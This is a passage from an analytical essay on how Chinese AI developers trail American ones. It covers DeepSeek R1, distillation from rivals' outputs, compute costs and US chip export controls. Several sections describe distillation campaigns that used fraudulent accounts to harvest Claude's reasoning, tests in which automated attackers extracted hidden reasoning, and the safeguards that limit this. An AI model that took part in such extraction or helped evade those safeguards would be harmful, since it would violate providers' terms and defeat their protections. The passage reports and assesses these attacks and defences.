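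DeepSeek still had to find out some things for itself. The supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes methods that failed. The team tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. Published work led the team to at least one of these failed methods, a search inspired by DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The team found that language offers far too many possible next moves.

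The size of the starting model was crucial. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME with DeepSeek's two early models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it worked with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. Anyone who had tried it earlier on a small model might reasonably have given up. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released only in December 2024, so the gap between o1-preview and R1 may partly reflect the wait for a strong enough base model.

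Other teams could skip much of the work of developing R1 because DeepSeek published the model's weights, reward rules, training settings and failed attempts, though not its training data. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the licence also let people train new models on R1's outputs. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by going through peer review.

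DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, could not be completely sure of this. But he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the training method was good enough without such copying. Those attempts are also the best evidence that the paper passed on a working method.

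Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in the same article that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". This is one researcher's impression, and some of those projects would presumably have begun after o1 even without R1, but R1 gave them settings to start from and a model to examine.

### Published and secret methods compared

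Rivals matched GPT-4 and o1, whose methods OpenAI withheld, sooner than they matched GPT-3, whose methods it published. This is the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy protected leads. Researchers waited 23 months for a copy of GPT-3. Another company's model took first place from GPT-4 in less than 12 months, although OpenAI had not disclosed even GPT-4's size, and an open-weight model matched GPT-4 after 16 months. R1 arrived about four months after o1-preview.

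The three cases are too few and too different to show that secrecy is useless. Even if secrecy made no difference, the one published case would be the slowest of the three about one time in three. In 2020 few organisations could afford to copy GPT-3 or had staff who knew how. By late 2024 many developers already had strong language models and only had to add a stage of training, which for R1 cost about $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

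The three waits also don't measure quite the same thing, since copying a model is different from beating it. OpenAI also didn't keep all its secrets equally well. OpenAI itself announced the main idea behind o1. Schneider and Hauser record that GPT-4's design became known in part after the programmer George Hotz described it on Wang and Fanelli's podcast.

Such comparisons also make secrecy look less effective than it is, because they include only methods that outsiders eventually learned about or matched. A company might have a training method that it has never announced and that no rival has found, and its models would look only a little better than expected. A proper test would need more than three famous models. It would follow many ideas of similar cost and difficulty, some published and some withheld, and record how long rivals took to use each one.

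### Finding the same idea independently

Rivals might also reach the same idea without learning it from each other, since they read the same older papers, use similar chips and work on the same problems. A company could stay ahead for longer by tightening its security if ideas mostly leak, or by delaying its product if rivals mostly learn from seeing it. Neither would help much if rivals make the discovery independently.

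DeepSeek had some of what it needed to build a reasoning model before OpenAI released o1. It had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, seven months earlier, and other researchers had been training models on the models' own successful chains of thought since 2022. One of DeepSeek's experiments might show that it had the central idea too. DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, and the resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own tuned version.

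It is unclear from the supplement whether DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1-preview came out or ran it later with a model from before that date. The second seems more likely, because DeepSeek chose the model to make sure it had never been trained on a reasoning model's output, and there was little reason to worry about that until o1 existed.

Dated records would be the best way to tell independent discovery from copying. A proposal or training log from the summer of 2024 would show that a team was already working on a reasoning model before o1-preview was released. A sudden change of plan in the week after the release would suggest that the demonstration prompted the work. Two teams might well both decide to reward correct answers, but if they also shared an odd setting or an unusual mistake, a leak would be the more likely explanation. Comparing rivals that had recently hired from OpenAI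 with equally able ones that had not would also help.

Timing across many cases would also help distinguish copying from independent discovery, because copies can only come after an announcement, while independent discoveries should come both before and after it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, which is consistent with copying or with a response to the demonstration. But a developer that was close to the same result in August 2024, the month before o1's release, would also have released its model afterwards, perhaps sooner than planned.

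Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method behind reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, working out the method accounted for very little of the time rivals took to release their own products. Anthropic may have learned nearly everything it needed from the announcement, received leaked information, or already had a similar project under way. Only Anthropic's records could show which, and companies rarely release such records unless a court orders them to.

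## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can keep its training methods secret, but customers who use its model can see what the model writes. A rival can collect that text and train its own model on it, which is usually called distillation. By 2026, American companies and officials were citing distillation as a main reason Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier.

### From teacher to student

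A developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A strong model, the teacher, answers them, often several times each. The developer throws out the bad answers, for example by checking results against known solutions or by running code against tests. The remaining answers become training data for another model, the student, which learns to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

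L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token the student assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it assigns 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore changes the student most on the teacher's tokens that it was unlikely to produce itself.

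Epoch AI points out that distillation, in its original, stricter meaning, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, because they also show which other tokens were almost as likely. A company can train on its own models' probabilities, but an outside customer usually gets only the text.

Distillation is a routine technique. Leading developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for Olmo 3, an open-weight model, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider this a breach of their terms of service.

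A student model learns much more from a teacher's reasoning than from its final answers alone. A final answer, such as the number 204, gives the student only a few tokens to imitate and doesn't show how to reach them. A written solution gives it thousands of tokens, each of which helps train it on what to do next. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

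### What students have learned

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on outputs from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, and on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

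The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 did much better. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens each, or around 4 billion tokens. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for four of the distilled models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while the distilled models use all of theirs.

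| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student did well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but badly on the science questions in GPQA. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The largest student kept about 80 per cent of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept about 19 per cent. A small model can apparently learn to work through a mathematics problem but may not be able to store the knowledge that GPQA requires. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised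 in mathematics, so their MATH scores overstate how much distillation helped.

DeepSeek also found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better when trained on R1's outputs than when trained by reinforcement learning alone. It solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47 per cent after large-scale reinforcement learning without them.

Lambert said in July 2026 that many researchers had tried and failed to improve open training sets by switching to a stronger teacher. The best open set still relied on QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model that he called ancient. He suspected that the students' earlier training was so close to Qwen's that another model's reasoning didn't suit them, but considered the question unanswered.

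In an internal study described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI measured how much a model's hidden reasoning helps in training another model. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what customers see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest computing budget tested, and the other copy did better at lower budgets.

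OpenAI still concluded that hiding the reasoning could limit the spread of hacking skills. The result is more modest than one might expect given how closely companies guard this data, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to understate it. But because both student models were trained on the teacher model's outputs, the comparison doesn't show how much distillation adds.

### Accusations and replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic observed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

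Anthropic said that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It went further in an essay on American leadership in AI, claiming that Chinese developers had come close only through their talent, loopholes in chip controls, and distillation. Anthropic explained why it named each of the three companies but didn't measure how much any of their models had gained from distillation.

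None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has since rejected such accusations several times, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. One accusation came from the White House, which said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on illicitly obtained American data, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can improve its model's architecture and also train on a rival's outputs.

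In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the total it had reported in February for the first three companies. Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models.

Anthropic competes with all these companies and advocates tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic. However, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns on their own services. Some analysts look for independent evidence by comparing the words and phrases that models overuse. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on outputs from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this method, and has also heard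 suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### How many months distillation is worth

The number of exchanges a developer collected is a poor guide to how much they improved its models. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure taken from Lambert. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected at least 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion. Yet in July 2026 Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand placed only Moonshot and Z.ai in the top group of open-weight developers. If large collections of Claude's outputs were enough, Alibaba and MiniMax should have been there too. The hosts also said that other developers could train on outputs from GLM or Kimi models, but would not catch up by doing that alone.

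Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute. The saving depends heavily on the test. For the models distilled from R1, it was several-fold on GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case.

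The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has converted the saving into months. According to ChinaTalk's summary in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP reasons that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of months to the lead, that equals a fourfold saving, close to Epoch AI's guess. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates rely on the models distilled from R1.

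A third figure is an internal DeepSeek estimate, which an unnamed source described to The Information and SBS reported in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. It puts DeepSeek three to six months behind the best American models, and nine months behind if it could no longer distil them at all. By that estimate, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months.

It is therefore reasonable to estimate that training on rivals' outputs saves Chinese developers three to six months, though the evidence is thin. That would explain much of why they are so close behind, but their own researchers would still do most of the work of building a strong model. None of these estimates covers the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

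Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argues that the benefit is growing, because a rival can use a strong American model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks this would be too slow and expensive, since a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered less than 1 per cent of a run that size. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, and to bring a gain of a few months in particular skills.

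### What copying cannot supply

A follower can distil a leader's model only once it has access to it. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a follower can start collecting data within a day of a release. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use. ChinaTalk's article suggests that if American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

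It is less clear whether a student can overtake its teacher. The loss in the formula is lowest when the student writes exactly as the teacher does, including its mistakes, so a student that perfectly imitated unfiltered answers would only match its teacher. All four Qwen students in the table scored below R1 on all three tests, but they were also smaller than R1.

A student that trains only on its teacher's correct solutions might learn to solve problems more reliably than the teacher does. A teacher that solves a certain kind of problem a quarter of the time will find at least one correct solution in eight attempts 90 per cent of the time, so filtering would still leave the student with solutions to most such problems. Students also surpassed their teachers in an OpenAI experiment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from much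 weaker ones, and the strong models consistently did better. They had presumably learned much of what they needed in earlier training, and the weak teachers' answers helped to bring it out.

These results don't show that a follower could overtake the leading model by distilling it. To do that, the follower would need a student model that was already as strong as the teacher in some respects, or a way to recognise answers that are better than the teacher's usual ones. In practice, developers add reinforcement learning after distillation, and if a student overtook its teacher, most of the gain would probably come from that stage.

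### The safeguards of autumn 2026

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, and in 2026 it and Anthropic made the hidden text harder to extract. Anthropic announced on 12 October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent, according to "early evidence". The company restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, blocks requests that appear designed to extract it, and bans the accounts involved. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the filter wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of requests.

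OpenAI published results from an internal test in November. Automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies measured their own safeguards, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic's figures are not an independent audit. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it notices, so a campaign it missed would make its safeguards look more effective.

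Followers may also manage without the hidden text. When a model writes software for a customer, the customer still sees the code and the steps the model takes to edit files and run tests. A follower can check the code, train on it and then use its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's article also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially.

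The clearest signs of a slowdown come from unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot had also slowed, and an insider said it was now distilling more from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to use. Safeguards at two companies may therefore do little more than push a follower to distill from other companies' models, although it might lose some time if those models are weaker.

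Benchmark scores don't yet confirm a slowdown. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when it came out in early November, but Moonshot could have collected much of its training data before the new safeguards. By late November the model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That gap is partly due to a jump by the American models and a recent change in the index. New American limits on rented chips also took effect on 19 November, so either those limits or the safeguards could cause later delays at Z.ai or Moonshot.

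## Computing power and the limits on buying it

A follower that has learned a leader's methods still has to pay for its own training run. The price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year, because developers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations and because newer chips perform each operation more cheaply. If a model costs K dollars to train now, matching it t years later costs

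cost(t) = K / (a × h)^t

Here a is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, and h is the factor by which the number of operations a dollar buys rises each year. The table shows the cost of matching a model that cost $100 million to train, if chip prices stay the same (h = 1).

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time for the cost to fall tenfold |
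|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 25 months |
| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | 12 months |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 7 months |

Cheaper chips would lower all these costs, but the choice of row affects them more. If the price of an operation fell by a quarter each year (an arbitrary figure), the $33 million in the first row would drop to about $25 million after one year.

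GPT-3 roughly fits the first row. Ben Cottier estimates that Meta copied it two years later for about an eighth of what OpenAI had spent on computing. That means the cost fell by a factor of almost three a year, both because chips got cheaper and because Meta didn't have to repeat some of OpenAI's experiments.

### How fast the cost falls

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 as the published range for *a*. The low end comes from a 2024 study that covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, and a study of open models found about 3 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

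The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of about a dozen scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and measures how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year. A mean that gave more weight to the scores the author trusted most was about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

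This method suits the question of how quickly followers can catch up, because it includes later stages of training and savings from distillation. But the rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year. In a comment on the full post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also thought that it overstated progress, since developers train newer models harder towards benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. Shah still agreed that 3 times a year was too low. He forecast that the compute needed to reach one score on the index would fall about 13-fold in a year.

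Ho and colleagues got a figure between these extremes by assuming that

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k describes how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation shared a training recipe and differed in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone would have given a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20.

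Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold. According to the essay, new algorithms probably do not explain most of this gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. Better training data probably accounts for much of it. Some of that data is text from stronger models, which a follower can get only after someone else has paid to train those models.

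Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If such improvements drive most of the progress, a developer with a small budget gains less from a new method than a richer rival, even when both know about it. The evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extended the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

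A fair central guess is that the cost for a follower to match a given model falls about tenfold a year. After one year, a follower could match a $100 million model for $10 million, but by then the leader would have trained a better one.

### What a larger budget buys

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Some of this extra compute goes to bigger training runs, but developers use most of their compute for experiments. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a developer without enough compute for a realistic test has to risk a whole training run on the method or do without it.

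Developers also need chips to serve customers, whose payments help buy more chips. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations.

Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute might help developers such as DeepSeek by pushing them to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing. A company planning an enormous run would lose more if such an idea failed. But OpenAI and Google had plenty of compute when they produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch therefore doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster, and thinks distillation probably makes up for only part of a tenfold gap in compute.

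Compute clearly helps, but estimates for individual models show that some developers use it much less efficiently than others. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 trillion trillion operations to train, one sixteenth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and scored 5 points higher on the ECI. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 took about 350 trillion trillion operations, almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek's R1, but scored slightly lower.

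A rough calculation converts a gap in compute into months. Suppose that a leader always has R times as much compute as a follower, that both use equally good methods, and that the compute of both grows by a factor of g each year. The follower's lag in years is then

lag = log R / log(a × g)

The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year, according to a figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites. If both developers' compute grows at that rate and better algorithms make compute 10 times as effective each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about seven and a half months behind. The lag is 11 months if algorithms make compute 3 times as effective each year, and five months if they make it 60 times as effective. If neither developer's compute grew, the lag with a tenfold algorithmic gain would be 12 months.

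### Seven months behind

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to this average. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper on V4 that the model was three to six months behind the frontier.

An average of seven months is close to what the formula gives for a tenfold gap, but the match may be partly luck. The tenfold figure compares the total spending of a few companies, not the compute of two countries' best models. The formula also assumes equally good methods, and estimates of *a* already include some of the benefit that followers get from distillation.

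In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the lag had stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute had too. It thought that export controls and huge new American data centres could widen the compute gap in the near term, and that China was unlikely to catch up much within two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

Amodei's estimate that China was six to 12 months behind was about the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* noted that Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks only ten weeks after he gave that estimate. This seemed to show a shorter lead, but in October Barry's measurement put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, still within Amodei's range.

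### Chips that Chinese companies could rent

American export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when followers can't buy enough compute, but they are a poor one because Chinese companies kept using the restricted chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and extended them a year later (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

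The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule always prohibited this.

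The trade was large. In January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

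Smuggling may have been another source of chips. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia Blackwell chips that it could not legally obtain in China. CFR points out that DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't name the training chips, although its V3 report did.

The policy also changed direction several times. In May 2025, BIS dropped a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register text capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers.

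The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the most direct attempt to stop the renting. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a company headquartered in China with computing equivalent to roughly 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count together, so a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run among small sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

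Chinese companies could still do useful work below the threshold. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second during training, 750 of them could repeat R1's training in about five months. But R1 came out in January 2025, and training a frontier model in 2027 will probably take many times more computing power. BIS also reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves.

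### Reported delays and a forecast of nine months

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late before the new rule could have had much effect. The rule could push the model's release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a source quoted by Reuters in The Business Times. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence.

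Moonshot has more to lose, because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers. One person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same person said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Moonshot is looking for more computing in Europe.

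Longer intervals between major releases would increase Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last one. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. If each model is about three months behind at release, the lag averages six months with a major release every six months and nine months with one every 12 months. Smaller updates in between, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would lower both averages. The lag of Chinese models as a group would grow less if another Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime.

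Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) forecasts that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to as much as nine months, up from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September for open-weight models. The article links the nine months to the loss of distillation, although its headline mentions export controls, and it gives no calculation. DeepSeek reportedly also estimated internally that it would lag by nine months without distillation, so the forecast may not be independent of that estimate. Tom's Hardware also blames Z.ai's delay on reduced access to chips, whereas Reuters' source said only that the new rule might add to the delay.

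Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform up to 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50,000 trillion when running a finished model. Huawei's chip has half the memory and about a fifth of the memory bandwidth, so it is somewhat less far behind on work that depends mainly on moving data. China could make up for weaker chips by using many more of them, if it could manufacture enough.

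### Did the controls work?

After more than three years of the controls, Chinese developers were still only about seven months behind. Critics can cite that short gap as evidence against the controls, while supporters can argue that it would have closed without them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the supporters' view, writing in CFR's collection that the controls helped produce the seven-month lead.

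Comparing the gap before and after the controls might have settled this, but the public ECI starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls. The early controls may also have taken effect slowly, since Chinese companies kept using the chips they had already bought.

Some developers that could buy chips freely also fell behind Chinese ones. France's Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 134.9 on the ECI in the Epoch AI table, compared with 139.3 for R1, which was almost four months older. In late summer 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI. Unrestricted access to chips was evidently not enough to keep a company at the frontier, so Chinese developers might have trailed OpenAI and Anthropic even without controls. But the comparison can also support McGuire, because if Moonshot could match Google with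 scarce and rented chips, it might have overtaken Google with as many chips as it wanted.

The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence that chips mattered to them. They paid to rent computing abroad, and Moonshot assumed in its own planning that work would slow severely without it. This makes it hard to argue that the controls failed because compute doesn't matter, and more plausible that they achieved little because they were easy to get around. The controls may still have raised costs and kept some projects small, but the size of that effect is unknown.

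McGuire also argues that fully cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead of years. That depends on how quickly the cost of matching a model falls. Suppose the controls froze Chinese compute while American compute kept growing by 4.1 times a year. By the reasoning behind the lag formula, China's lag would grow by about five months a year if a is 10, and about seven if a is 3. A lag of seven months would then take roughly two and a half to four years to grow to two years. A complete freeze is an extreme assumption, because China makes its own chips and BIS can grant licences. But the lag would grow faster if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed China's algorithmic progress.

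The November rule could provide a better test during 2027, because Chinese developers depend on rented chips to different degrees. Moonshot relies on them heavily, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. If Moonshot fell further behind and DeepSeek didn't, the rule would be a likely cause. If both fell behind by similar amounts, the rule's effect would be hard to separate from that of the safeguards against distillation that Anthropic announced five weeks earlier.

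## Why followers can gain faster than the leader

If a leader always has ten times as much compute as a follower, the follower stays roughly the same number of months behind, but those months may come to matter less. Each increase in compute seems to reduce a model's errors by less than the last one did, so the follower has more to gain from its next increase than the leader does. The two developers' models could become hard to tell apart.

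### Diminishing returns to compute

This argument usually starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest is the reducible loss, and for training compute C it is

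reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.05 and the leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower. The leader's reducible loss is then 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, times the follower's, which makes it 11 per cent lower. If the follower starts at 1, the leader starts at 0.891 and the gap is 0.109. Once both have increased their effective compute a millionfold, the follower is at 0.501, the leader is at 0.447, and the gap has halved to 0.055. The follower has cut its loss by 0.499 and the leader by 0.445. A millionfold increase takes about 3.7 years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods make it ten times as effective each year.

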